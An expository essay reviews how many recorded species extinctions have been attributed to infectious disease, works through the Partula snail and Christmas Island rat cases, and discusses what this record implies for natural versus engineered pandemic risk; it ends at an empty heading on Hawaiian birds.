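# Species driven extinct by infectious disease, and what they show about natural and laboratory-related pandemic risk

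## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Infectious disease is a minor cause of recorded species extinctions. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) cites a count that attributes about 3.7% of them to disease. The probable victims include frogs, Hawaiian land birds, a Polynesian snail and the two native rats of Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. The pathogens (disease-causing organisms or agents) that biologists have blamed all evolved in nature, and no laboratory made or altered any of them. These extinctions are the only completed examples we have for judging whether a disease could end the human species, and whether it would come from the wild or from a laboratory.

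People have drawn opposite conclusions from extinctions caused by disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked how much it is worth spending to keep biological weapons from ending humanity. They grant that there are good reasons to doubt any disease could do this, since it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade detection and treatment. They reply, in part, that disease has driven species extinct, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. In an online forum, a commenter cited similar evidence (at least two species probably driven extinct by pathogens, plus the near-disappearance of the Taíno people of the Caribbean) but found it reassuring, reasoning that there should be more cases if natural pandemics were that dangerous. The shortage of cases also made the commenter slightly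 more doubtful about engineered pandemics. Another participant answered that there was good evidence for more than two such extinctions, and quoted a passage on Hawaiian birds and the Christmas Island rats.

Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from loose use of words, starting with "risk". "Pandemic risk" may mean how often outbreaks start, how severe they become, or whether one could kill every member of a species. A very severe epidemic can still leave survivors. According to figures that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, the Western Abenaki of northeastern North America lost 98% of their population after exposure to European diseases, a loss that few recorded epidemics have matched.

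Whether a disease wipes out a species depends partly on how it spreads. Under density-dependent transmission, spread slows as hosts become scarcer, so the pathogen can die out while some hosts remain. Under frequency-dependent transmission, spread depends on the share of hosts infected, so it doesn't slow just because the population shrinks. A disease can also persist in a reservoir host, a species or life stage that carries the pathogen without dying out, and keep infecting more vulnerable hosts nearby until none remain.

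### When a species counts as extinct

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains the Red List, a worldwide catalogue of species, their risk of extinction and the threats they face. In its *Red List Categories and Criteria*, IUCN (2012) calls a species Extinct when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Hardly anyone witnesses that death, so assessors presume extinction once exhaustive surveys throughout the species' historic range have failed to find a single individual. The surveys have to cover known and expected habitat, at the right times of day and year, over a period that suits the species' life cycle.

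A species is Extinct in the Wild when the same kind of search finds none in its old range but some individuals survive in captivity, in cultivation or in a naturalised population well outside that range. A frog species that a fungus has wiped out in every stream but that a zoo still breeds belongs in this category and does not count as extinct.

The IUCN SSC Amphibian Specialist Group's *The Global Amphibian Assessment Guide* (2024) allows assessors to tag a Critically Endangered species as Possibly Extinct when it is probably extinct but there is a small chance that a population survives. The number of species counted as driven extinct by disease depends on whether these species are included.

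Biologists also use "extinct" for smaller losses. In its glossary entry *extinction*, IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, applies the word to the loss of a single population (local extinction), of all the populations in a country, continent or ocean (regional extinction), and of the whole species. It also includes functional extinction, in which a species survives but in numbers too low to play its former ecological role. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease that attacks hibernating bats, has caused local or regional extinctions of several bat species in North America, but these do not show that the fungus can eliminate a whole species. Studies of disease often group these kinds of loss together. McCallum and colleagues, for example, deliberately include major declines and functional extinctions, even where something other than disease may have killed the last individuals.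 From here on, "extinct" without a qualifier means that no living individual remains anywhere.

### What the Red List records about causes

*Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors had evaluated 172,620 species for the Red List by 2025. About 45% of them are plants, 38% vertebrates and 17% invertebrates, and the list covers only a tiny fraction of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and fungi. Any rate calculated from the list therefore describes the assessed species, which are an unrepresentative sample of life on Earth.

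The list also holds limited information on causes. Under the documentation standards of IUCN (2013), assessors who list a species as Extinct must give the date of the last record, describe the surveys and name the major threats, using codes from a standard scheme. The standards recommend, but do not require, noting when each threat operated. Recording a threat's scope (how much of the population it affected) and severity (how steep a decline it caused) is optional. Disease has no top-level class of its own in the scheme and shares class 8 with invasive species and problematic genes (IUCN A.P.E.S. Portal).

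A disease code in a species' entry means that the assessors considered disease a major threat, but it doesn't measure how much disease contributed to the extinction. Assessors can correctly list a species as extinct even if they are wrong about the cause, because the listing rests on surveys. The IUCN (2022) guidelines treat the list of threats as part of the supporting documentation. Akçakaya and colleagues write of living species that "it is often easier to determine that a species is threatened than why". The cause is even harder to determine for extinct species, because nobody can infect the animals to see whether they fall ill.

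### Pathogens, and what it means for one to be the cause

An infectious disease is one that passes between individuals directly, through another species such as a mosquito, or through infective stages in water or soil. Viruses and bacteria are the familiar causes, but McCallum and colleagues also include fungi, single-celled parasites, many-celled parasites such as mites, prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) and transmissible cancer cells, such as those that pass between Tasmanian devils and grow into tumours in the new host.

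Most of the best-known extinction cases involve fungi or single-celled parasites. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd) causes the amphibian skin disease chytridiomycosis. A single-celled parasite causes the bird malaria that mosquitoes spread in Hawaii, and another infected the Christmas Island rats. Most of the great human epidemics have instead been viral, like influenza and smallpox, or bacterial, like plague.

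Disease is the sole cause of an extinction if it did all the damage, and a contributing cause if it was one of several factors. Most extinctions have several causes. Disease may kill most of a population before predators or a bad winter kill the rest, or hunting and habitat loss may do most of the damage before disease kills the last individuals. In the second case, disease is the final cause but not the main one.

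A microsporidian, a microscopic parasite, killed the last known individuals of the Polynesian land snail *Partula turgida* in a captive colony at London Zoo. McCallum and colleagues consider this one of the very few extinctions whose immediate cause is beyond dispute. But other factors had already wiped out the snail in the wild, so whether it counts as "driven extinct by disease" depends on whether the phrase refers to the cause of the last deaths or of the whole decline.

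### Natural, introduced, laboratory-related, engineered

A pathogen has a natural origin if it evolved without human modification, regardless of how it reached its hosts. It is introduced if people, their goods or their animals carried it to hosts that had never been exposed to it. A pathogen can be both, like bird malaria in Hawaii, which evolved naturally and was introduced to the islands.

An engineered pathogen is one whose properties people have deliberately changed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite experiments on mousepox, a virus of mice, that produced a version with a fatality rate of 100%. A laboratory-related outbreak is any outbreak that research, vaccine work or a trial started, whether or not anyone had altered the pathogen. If a technician catches an unmodified wild influenza virus at work and passes it on, the outbreak is laboratory-related even though the virus has a natural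 origin. "Natural" and "laboratory" can therefore both apply to the same outbreak, although people often treat them as opposites.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If a commuter's train has run late on 10 of the past 100 working days, the base rate of delays is 10%. Suppose it snowed on five of those days and the train was late on four of those five. If snow is forecast for tomorrow, snowy days look like the better reference class. Their base rate is 80%, but that figure comes from only five days. Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them.

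Millett and Snyder-Beattie face the same choice when they estimate how often states use biological weapons. Historians recorded 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Dividing 18 by 85 years gives roughly a 20% chance per year. They then cut this to about 10%, because most of the cases predate the Biological Weapons Convention and involved countries that have since closed their programmes, and many happened during wars between great powers, which are rare. Unlike the division, the halving depends on a judgement about whether the past cases resemble the present, and another analyst could have cut the figure by more or less.

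### The two arguments

With these terms in hand, it is possible to write out the two opposing readings of the extinction record. Argument A treats the record as a warning about nature:

- A1. Infectious disease has driven some species to extinction.
- A2. In every known case the pathogen was natural.
- A3. What has ended other species is a good guide to what endangers humans.
- Conclusion: nature is the main source of pandemic danger.

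Argument B starts from how short the list is:

- B1. Natural pathogens have hardly ever ended a species.
- B2. What has hardly ever happened to other species is unlikely to happen to humans.
- B3. Laboratories and engineering can produce pathogens more dangerous than those that evolve in nature.
- Conclusion: the danger of human extinction from disease lies mainly with laboratories and engineering.

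The claim that disease has driven species extinct (A1) depends on how strict a standard of proof one sets for causation. The claim that all the pathogens were natural (A2) depends on whether "natural" includes pathogens that people shipped across an ocean. The claim that such extinctions hardly ever happen (B1) depends on how many there have been and what they are counted against. Both arguments then apply the evidence from animals to humans (A3 and B2), but draw opposite inferences from it. The claim about laboratories (B3) is about what technology can do and does not come from the extinction record. A's conclusion covers pandemics of every size, while B's covers only extinction.

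Prominent writers have reached B's conclusion, though not always by B's argument. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the frogs and the rat to show that extinction by disease is possible, then argue that natural evolution is unlikely to produce the worst imaginable pathogen. They rely on optimal virulence theory, which holds that a pathogen that harms its host too badly often loses chances to spread, so selection tends to work against extreme deadliness. They suggest that biotechnology might combine traits that evolution keeps apart. They also report an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. They call these estimates subjective and probably unreliable.

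The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, reasons from humanity's survival so far instead of from animals. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he points out that humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if all natural hazards together carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he argues that human-made risks deserve most of the effort and that a bioengineered pandemic and out-of-control AI are the most likely causes of human extinction.

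Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, disputes Ord's claim that the present century is one of unprecedented existential risk. One commenter took Fodor to be saying that a pathogen able to end humanity is very likely impossible, and objected that something can be physically possible even if evolution cannot produce it. The commenter agreed that such a pathogen would be very hard to find, but expected people to get much better at searching over the next hundred years.

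## How many recorded extinctions have been attributed to disease

Almost every published figure for how often disease drives species extinct goes back to one count, by Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006) in *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment*. They noted that biologists put disease among the top five causes of extinction, mostly on anecdotal evidence. To check the evidence, they reviewed the 2004 Red List and journal articles in the Web of Science database. Of 833 plant and animal species that had died out since 1500, 31 (3.7%) had infectious disease listed among the causes.

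The 31 consist of 18 birds, nine amphibians, three mammals and one snail. Most of the birds lived in Hawaii, and many were honeycreepers, a group of finches found only there, according to *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013).

The 3.7% is therefore an average over groups that differ a great deal. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, took 989 species extinctions from a recent edition of the Red List. About 28% were gastropods (snails and slugs) and 17% were birds, or roughly 277 gastropods and 168 birds. The 18 birds in the 2006 count are about 11% of that bird total, and the one snail is less than half a percent of the gastropod total. These percentages are rough because the counts come from different years, but that can't explain such a wide gap. Either disease causes a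 much larger share of extinctions in birds than in snails, or people look for it much more in birds.

Smith and colleagues also attributed 25 of the 724 extinctions since 1900 to disease, or 3.5%. Subtracting these from the overall totals leaves six disease cases among 109 earlier extinctions, or 5.5%, but six cases are too few to support a trend. The 109 also looks low for four centuries. Wiens and Saban found that birds lost almost as many genera in the 1800s as in the 1900s, and that plants lost equal numbers in each. The split at 1900 may depend on how unwitnessed extinctions are dated, so the 3.5% is less reliable than the overall 3.7%.

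The share was about twice as high among living species listed as Critically Endangered, the Red List category just short of extinction. Disease contributed to the listing of 223 out of 2,852 species, or 7.8%. In over half of those cases, the threat was only hypothesised or predicted. Excluding them leaves at most 111 species, or 3.9%. MacPhee and Greenwood report that about three-quarters of the Critically Endangered species threatened by disease were amphibians, so the higher share largely reflects the frog declines of recent decades. Many of those frogs had not yet been missing long enough, or searched for thoroughly enough, to count as extinct.

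### Disease never appears alone

Disease was not the only listed cause in any of the 31 cases. Smith and colleagues tested whether disease acts alone less often than chance would predict. If disease behaved like other threats, it would sometimes be the only cause listed, so one can calculate how unlikely it would be to find no such cases.

*The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) provides a benchmark for "other threats". It examined the 2023 Red List entries of 338 species that were extinct or extinct in the wild and had invasive species listed as a possible cause. Invasive species were the only cause in about 25% of them. At that rate, disease would be the only cause in about eight of the 31 cases, and the chance of finding none would be 0.75³¹, or about 1 in 7,500.

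That number overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 31 extinctions as independent. Most of the birds lived in the same archipelago, faced the same mosquitoes and forest clearance, and were probably assessed by the same group of people. An assessor who lists "malaria, habitat loss, introduced rats" for one honeycreeper is likely to list the same causes for the next. If the 31 amount to only ten independent cases, the chance of seeing no sole-cause extinction rises to about 6%, so finding none would be weak evidence.

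Even a solid result would have two possible explanations. Disease may rarely be able to wipe out a species that nothing else is harming. Or, because the ships that carried pathogens to islands also carried rats, cats, livestock and settlers, an extinction with a new disease as its only possible cause would be rare however deadly the disease was. The Red List entries cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they record which threats were present and not what each one did.

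### Checking the 31

The list of 31 needs several corrections. Two of its species had died out in the wild but survived in captivity, so they do not count as extinct under the definition used here.

Some of the frogs have since been found alive. Two Ecuadorian harlequin toads, *Atelopus ignescens* and *Atelopus longirostris*, and the Honduran frog *Craugastor milesi* were all considered extinct in 2004, with the chytrid fungus Bd among the suspected causes. Biologists found the Honduran frog again in 2008 and both toads in 2016. These three species no longer count as extinctions, but their reappearance doesn't show that disease was harmless to them, since all three had collapsed to tiny remnants. The golden toad of Costa Rica and Australia's two gastric-brooding frogs, which vanished in the same wave of declines, are still listed as Extinct on the Red List.

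The passenger pigeon and the thylacine are certainly extinct, but they count as "disease-related" only because that category includes any species with disease listed as a factor, however small or doubtful. Hunters destroyed the pigeon, once among the most abundant birds in North America, within a few decades, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. The thylacine was a striped marsupial predator in Tasmania, where farmers and bounty hunters killed it in large numbers. People have suggested that disease hastened both extinctions, but without a diagnosis.

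The list also omits the two native rats of Christmas Island, which MacPhee and Greenwood treat as the best case for disease as the primary cause of extinction in any mammal. Both rats had been extinct for about a century, but they are missing from the list because the DNA study that made the case for disease appeared in 2008, two years after the count.

Together, these corrections remove seven species from the list and add two, neither of them a new extinction, which leaves 26.

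### The share under stricter and looser rules

The table below starts from the published figure and applies the corrections one at a time. It removes any species that turns out not to be extinct from both the disease cases and the total extinctions. It removes the passenger pigeon and thylacine only from the disease cases, because they are still extinct. It adds the Christmas Island rats only to the disease cases, because the total already included them.

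| Rule | Disease cases | All extinctions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2006 | 31 | 833 | 3.7% |
| Remove two species extinct only in the wild | 29 | 831 | 3.5% |
| Also remove three frogs found alive | 26 | 828 | 3.1% |
| Also remove passenger pigeon and thylacine | 24 | 828 | 2.9% |
| Add the two Christmas Island rats | 26 | 828 | 3.1% |
| Strict: only cases with laboratory evidence from the dying population | 3 | 828 | 0.4% |
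| Loose: any plausible case, including frogs not yet listed as Extinct | about 95 | 981 to 1,051 | 9.0% to 9.7% |

The corrected share is therefore about 3%. Miscounting by one frog would change it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The 828 presumably still include other species that are extinct only in the wild, but removing even 60 of them would raise the share only to 3.4%.

The strict row contains three species, the snail *Partula turgida* and the two rats, and each is open to challenge. A parasite killed the last snails, but an introduced predatory snail had already eliminated the species in the wild. Researchers found the suspected parasite in museum specimens of only one of the rat species, and they inferred that disease killed the other because it disappeared at the same time. Requiring proof that disease caused the whole decline, and excluding inference, could reduce the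 count to one.

The loose row includes 25 species that are not amphibians: the 18 birds, three mammals and one snail of the original list, two rats, and the eelgrass limpet, a small sea snail of the North Atlantic coast. The limpet was not itself infected, but a wasting disease killed the eelgrass it lived on, and MacPhee and Greenwood describe its loss as an indirect effect of disease. The remaining 70 species are amphibians, based on the figure of more than 70 extinctions that McCallum and colleagues give for Bd. Some of them are not yet listed as Extinct on the Red List, so the total number of extinctions has to increase along with the number attributed to disease. The smaller total, 981, is Peh and Bird's number of species extinct or extinct in the wild in 2023. The larger total adds all 70 amphibians, assuming that none were already included.

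The share of recorded extinctions attributed to disease ranges from under half a percent to nearly ten percent, a factor of about 25, mostly because of the choice of counting rule. A single fungus accounts for roughly three-quarters of the count under the looser rule. People who say that disease "hardly ever" or "often" ends a species are usually relying on one of these rules without naming it.

Even an exact figure for the share of extinctions attributed to disease would not give the chance that, in a given year, a species meets a disease that could drive it extinct, because the figure covers only species that died out.

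### Why the count may be too low

Before the late nineteenth century nobody could identify a pathogen, so nobody could record one as a cause of death. Wiens and Saban found that the three worst decades for genus extinctions were the 1870s, the 1890s and the 1900s, when microbiology was new and few microbiologists were examining dying birds on Pacific islands. For most species that vanished then or earlier, any disease entry on the Red List was inferred later.

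Reconstruction requires tissue, which is seldom available. MacPhee and Greenwood explain that DNA breaks down after death and that a sample holds much less of the pathogen's DNA than of the host's, so the pathogen becomes undetectable first. The Christmas Island case could be reconstructed only because naturalists had collected rats both before and after the parasite arrived. McCallum and colleagues expect such samples to be missing for almost all other historical extinctions.

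Invertebrates are a larger gap in the record. Few specialists study any given group of them, so an epidemic can easily go unnoticed. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that assessors have evaluated only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species, and arthropods, which make up 77% of animal species, remain poorly studied. Unrecorded extinctions are missing from the total as well as from the disease cases, so they make the disease share too low only if disease caused a larger proportion of them than of the recorded extinctions. Nobody knows whether it did. The *Partula* snails are one example against it. Peh and Bird cite an estimate that one introduced predator, the rosy wolfsnail, wiped out 51 species in the snails' family in less than ten years.

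The way biologists classify threats can also hide the role of disease. McCallum and colleagues observe that biologists often treat disease as a special case of introduced species. An extinction caused by a pathogen that arrived with an invasive rat can then be attributed to the rat alone. There is some direct evidence that disease is under-listed as a threat to living animals. *The Current Status of the World's Primates* compares the threats on the Red List with those in the previous five years of research papers. In the average primate group, the papers reported disease in about a quarter of species, while the Red List included it for 8.5%. Part of that gap may reflect a sensible threshold for listing a threat, since a paper can report a disease in a monkey population without showing that it could drive the species extinct.

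Peh and Bird put the proportion of extinctions with a known cause at only about a quarter. Counting only those would reduce the total from 833 to about 208, and the three best-supported disease cases would make up 1.4% of it. Using all 31 disease cases would give 15%, but most of the 31 have no established cause either, so the same standard would exclude them.

### Why it may be too high

Assessors are supposed to help prevent extinctions, so it makes sense for them to list suspected threats to a living species. If disease might be killing the last population of a frog, a false alarm does less harm than a missed epidemic. But the entry can stay on record after the frog is extinct, and then the precaution looks like a finding about why it died out. Such entries were common in Smith and colleagues' breakdown of the Critically Endangered species, where over half the disease threats were hypothesised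 or predicted.

Biologists may also blame disease more often in declining species because they look harder for it there. *The Threat of Disease Increases as Species Move Toward Extinction* (Heard and colleagues, 2013) compared amphibians, birds and mammals across the Red List's categories of risk. The share of species threatened by disease rose steadily from the safest category to Critically Endangered, and disease was seldom the only threat. The paper lists closer searching among several possible reasons for the rise. Most animals carry parasites of some kind, so a closer search will usually find one, and it is easy to suspect that parasite of causing the decline.

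How researchers code the causes of extinction can matter more than any of this. Peh and Bird describe a dispute between two teams that used the same data. The first linked 2% of extinctions to invasive species, while the second reviewed the causes species by species and got 25%. Nobody has rechecked the disease entries in this way, and there is no reason to think their share would change less.

The concentration of recorded extinctions in Hawaii also makes it harder to generalise. According to Mongabay's summary of a 2025 study of 912 extinctions, nearly two-thirds of the species were confined to islands, and almost a quarter of those island species were in Hawaii. That is about 150 species, or one in six of all the extinctions in the study. Hawaii is also where introduced malaria and pox infected birds with no history of exposure to either. If naturalists had documented another archipelago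 as thoroughly, the share of recorded extinctions attributed to disease might be quite different, either higher or lower.

### Later counts

Reviewers since 2006 have mostly repeated the original numbers. Brand (2014), in *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research*, repeats the figures of 25 of 724 and 223 of 2,852, and adds that few of the cases had been studied enough to show that disease contributed at all. McCallum and colleagues still used the figure of 31 of 833 in 2024, but argued that it was probably too low.

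MacPhee and Greenwood more usefully went through the animal groups one at a time. For invertebrates, they found the *Partula* snail, the limpet and a few inconclusive cases. For mammals, they accepted only the study of the Christmas Island rats, and noted that well-known epidemics in lions, apes, ferrets and Tasmanian devils had not yet driven any species extinct. They gave no number for amphibians because, although perhaps 120 species had disappeared, too many causes overlapped. They concluded that the role of disease may have been underestimated. That is a reasonable suspicion on their evidence, but they found too few firm cases to show it.

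*One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* gives a looser list. It attributes to disease the loss of the eelgrass limpet and about a third of the Hawaiian honeycreepers, and the extinction in the wild of the black-footed ferret, a North American predator of prairie dogs. Conservationists have since bred the ferret in captivity, vaccinated it against plague and returned it to the prairies, so it is no longer extinct in the wild.

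The newest large studies of extinction and its causes do not replace the 2006 figure. The 912 extinctions in Mongabay's summary come from work by Kristen Saban and John Wiens in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025), their university's account of the work, reports invasive species as the main cause on islands and habitat loss as the main cause on continents. The invaders it describes are predators and competitors such as rats, pigs and goats, and it gives no separate share for disease.

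In Peh and Bird's data, introduced pathogens acting alone can account for at most about 13 of the 981 species in the total, or 1.4%, and probably for far fewer. Invasive species alone caused 84 of the extinctions. Molluscs caused 52% of those 84, mammals 23% and plants 9%. The remaining 16%, or about 13 species, covers every other kind of invader, including fish, insects and reptiles as well as fungi and microbes. The upper limit of 13 excludes pathogens that assessors regarded as native or of unknown origin. It also excludes extinctions in which disease was one of several causes, as it was in all 31 of the original cases.

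The Red List has recently added extinctions faster than anyone has sorted them by cause. It added six in October 2025, according to The Wildlife Society's *Half of world's bird species in decline*. One was the Christmas Island shrew, which lived on the same island as the rats. MacPhee and Greenwood had already noted that the shrew outlived the rats by many decades and that nobody had seen it since 1985. They added that old specimens, if any exist, might show whether disease was involved.

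Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reported that the July 2026 edition of the Red List covered 175,909 species and confirmed the extinction of five marsupials. *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (2026) gives the new entries for all animals: six mammals, four fish, four snails and an insect. Most had disappeared decades earlier. One of the mammals, a small kangaroo relative called the brush-tailed bettong, has no confirmed record since the 1920s. McCallum and colleagues mention a speculation that mange, a skin disease caused by mites, brought about the collapse of Western Australia's mammals in the late 1800s. If confirmed, this could add several marsupials to the disease count, but the hypothesis is about the region and there is no diagnosis for any of the newly listed species.

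The old percentage is also cited in the literature on human survival. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) opens its discussion of biological threats by stating that disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The figure comes from the 2006 paper, which used data only up to the 2004 Red List, so the end date cannot be right. The chapter does keep the word "contributing", which people often omit when they quote the number. To replace the old percentage, someone would have to read the threat entries of about a thousand extinct species and grade the evidence for disease in each, much as Peh and Bird did for 338 species and a different threat.

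## What it takes to show that a disease ended a species

The share of extinctions attributed to disease varies so widely because people accept different standards of proof. A convincing case would combine four kinds of evidence:

- The dying animals carried the pathogen, and it had damaged them badly enough to kill them.
- The pathogen was absent before the decline began.
- The pathogen is lethal to that particular host.
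- Rival causes, such as hunting, predators or lost habitat, do not explain the decline equally well.

Finding a pathogen in carcasses proves little without other evidence. Saiga antelopes in central Asia usually carry the bacterium *Pasteurella multocida* without symptoms, but McCallum and colleagues report that in hot, humid conditions it has killed up to 60% of the species. Examining the carcasses alone would not reveal the role of the weather.

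Assumptions about when a disease arrived can also be wrong. Biologists first thought koala retrovirus, which causes cancer in koalas, had entered Australia within the past 200 years. Museum skins showed it was already widespread in the north by the late 1800s, and its slow evolution suggests koalas had lived with it for much longer.

Researchers need to test how lethal a disease is to the host in question because even closely related species can differ in susceptibility. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome has killed millions of little brown bats in North America. A European bat of the same genus carries the same fungus, but according to MacPhee and Greenwood, infected bats of that species die no more often than uninfected ones.

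An experiment can show whether a pathogen kills a living species. The classic procedure, called Koch's postulates after the bacteriologist Robert Koch, is to isolate the microbe from a sick animal, infect a healthy one with it, and isolate it again from the newly infected animal. Daszak and Cunningham (1998), in *Wildlife disease biology comes of age*, report that experimental infection with the chytrid fungus killed frogs. Nobody can infect an extinct host, and the pathogen may have died out too. MacPhee and Greenwood point out that even the 1918 influenza virus does not formally meet Koch's standard, because scientists rebuilt it from genetic sequences in victims' tissue and never isolated the live virus.

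They therefore expect most studies of past extinctions to show only correlation, and suggest asking whether the proposed cause has had the same effect repeatedly. A cause that has affected many species over time is more plausible than one proposed for a single case.

Koch's postulates also apply to individuals, so meeting them doesn't show that a disease can drive a population extinct. McCallum and colleagues concentrate on diseases that cause "additive mortality", meaning deaths that would not have happened otherwise. A disease that mostly kills animals already about to starve can be lethal in every experiment and still leave the population no smaller.

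### The last snails in London Zoo

The last members of *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian snail, died in captivity, so pathologists had their bodies to examine. The species came from the island of Raiatea, where it was wiped out by the rosy wolfsnail, a predator that people had released to control an introduced African snail. Morris (1996), in *Extinction of one snail but hope for others*, reports that an expedition rescued *P. turgida* from Raiatea in 1991 and that the last one died in London Zoo on 1 January 1996.

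Cunningham and Daszak (1998), in *Extinction of a species of land snail due to infection*, examined the last snails after their colony crashed. They identified the cause of death as a microsporidian of the genus *Steinhausia*, and believed theirs was the first definitive report of an infectious disease causing an extinction. In an article for conservationists, they reported that every snail they examined, including the last of the species, had extensive damage to its digestive gland. Schloegel (2006), with Daszak as corresponding author, described the snail's extinction as the only published case of a proven extinction by infectious disease.

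The post-mortems are good evidence that the parasite was present and harming the snails. They are weaker evidence of when it arrived, because nobody had tested healthy snails from the colony beforehand. MacPhee and Greenwood note that *Steinhausia* might have been there all along, in which case a change in diet, crowding or temperature may have made a tolerable infection deadly.

The evidence that the parasite was lethal to *P. turgida* is indirect. Some *Steinhausia* species infect the eggs of mussels and other bivalves and reduce their fertility, but biologists do not regard them as a severe threat to any natural bivalve population. Cunningham and Daszak cite other members of the genus that kill aquatic snails. The parasite could not be tested on *P. turgida* itself because no healthy snails could be spared.

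Even the diagnosis is now in some doubt. In *Extinct in the Wild*, Smith, Abeli and colleagues traced 96 species that at some point since 1950 survived only in captivity or cultivation. They report that taxonomists have reclassified the London snails as *Partula clarkei*, and that later work has questioned whether the microsporidian was the cause. McCallum and colleagues therefore seem too confident in calling the immediate cause unequivocal.

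Other *Partula* species also died out in captivity: *P. aurantia* in 1991, *P. arguta* in 1995, *P. labrusca* in 2002 and *P. faba* in 2015. The survey lists no disease for any of these four. Small captive colonies evidently fail fairly often, and almost any setback can wipe out a colony when only a few animals are left. The damaged digestive glands still make the parasite the most likely cause of death for the last *P. turgida*, but this is not certain.

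The survey also describes a similar case that rarely appears in lists of extinctions by disease. Conservationists collected the snail *Aylacostoma stigmaticum* in 1993, before a new artificial lake flooded its habitat. The last known wild population had disappeared by 1996, and in 2011 a disease outbreak killed the captive snails. The staff suspected a virus but never identified one. The Red List still classed the species as Extinct in the Wild in 2022, so a count of species listed as Extinct would have missed it.

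In both cases the disease killed a remnant that depended on people to survive, so neither is much help in judging whether a disease can wipe out a large, wild population.

### The rats of Christmas Island

Christmas Island had two native species of wild rat, Maclear's rat (*Rattus macleari*) and the bulldog rat (*Rattus nativitatis*). Early collectors described the island's rats as abundant in 1887. People settled the island in the 1890s to mine phosphate, and in 1899 black rats came ashore, probably from the ship *Hindustan*. Soon afterwards, people saw apparently sick Maclear's rats crawling along footpaths. There are no sightings of either native species after 1905, and both were probably extinct by 1908.

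H. E. Durham, a parasitologist working on the island at the time, examined some of the rats. He suggested that fleas from the black rats had infected them with a trypanosome, a single-celled parasite that lives in the blood. A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested his idea by searching skin samples from 21 museum rat specimens for trypanosome DNA. They found it in six, and in five of those it exactly matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite of rats.

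| Specimens | Collected | Tested | With trypanosome DNA | Fully confirmed on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maclear's rat | 1900–1903 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Black rat, including six supposed hybrids | 1900–1902 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Bulldog rat | Before 1899 | 3 | 0 | – |

Only two of the six infected animals were native rats, and only one of those two results held up fully on retesting. Durham had already reported trypanosomes in that rat, so the firmest DNA result for the native rats confirms what he found in one of his own specimens.

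Comparing rats from before and after 1899 also means comparing two species, because all the early specimens are bulldog rats and all the later native ones are Maclear's rats. Wyatt and colleagues state that no Maclear's rat from before 1899 was available to study. Their sample list also contradicts McCallum and colleagues, who write that museums have specimens of both species from both periods.

Three negative specimens from before 1899 are too few to show that the parasite was absent then. Of the 18 rats collected after the black rats arrived, six, or one third, tested positive. If the parasite had been equally common before 1899, the chance that three rats would all test negative is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If we count only the three fully confirmed positives, the chance rises to (5/6)³, or about 58%. Wyatt and colleagues say that the negative results are not decisive. The native rats' isolation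 is a better reason to think the parasite was new. Their DNA shows no sign of interbreeding with black rats.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether *T. lewisi* was deadly enough to wipe out the native rats. Most black rats survive it, although it can kill pregnant females or end their pregnancies. Wyatt and colleagues argue that rats with no history of exposure would have been far more vulnerable, which is plausible but can't be tested now. They also searched for only one kind of pathogen, and black rats from a ship could have carried several. If a virus from the same ship had killed the native rats, *T. lewisi* could still have turned up in the museum skins.

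The study is more useful for testing other explanations. Some naturalists had thought that Maclear's rat disappeared by interbreeding with the newly arrived black rats, because certain specimens had fur intermediate between the two. DNA showed that all six supposed hybrids were ordinary black rats.

The remaining alternative explanation is competition and predation by black rats. Wyatt and colleagues reply that black rats live alongside the Pacific rat on all eight of the Marshall Islands where black rats occur, and in some places have probably done so for centuries. They add that the Christmas Island shrew, which should not catch a rat trypanosome, survived until at least 1985.

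Neither comparison is very close. The Pacific rat is a widespread species that had met other rats before, and a shrew competes less with black rats than another rat would. The shrew's extinction barely changes the argument, because the shrew outlived the native rats by more than 75 years.

The oldest evidence, sightings of sick rats wandering along footpaths, may also be the strongest, because competition alone would not be expected to cause this. MacPhee and Greenwood add that rats breed fast and adapt well, so the loss of two species within about ten years needs an unusual explanation. An epidemic of some kind is likely, and *T. lewisi* is the best candidate for the pathogen, at least in Maclear's rat.

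Reviewers' verdicts on this case are not fully independent, because MacPhee, Greenwood and Daszak all worked on the 2008 study. MacPhee and Greenwood accept no other mammal case. The original paper claims only a "verified correlation in time" between a new pathogen and an extinction, which describes the evidence better than the verdicts do.

### The forest birds of Hawaii

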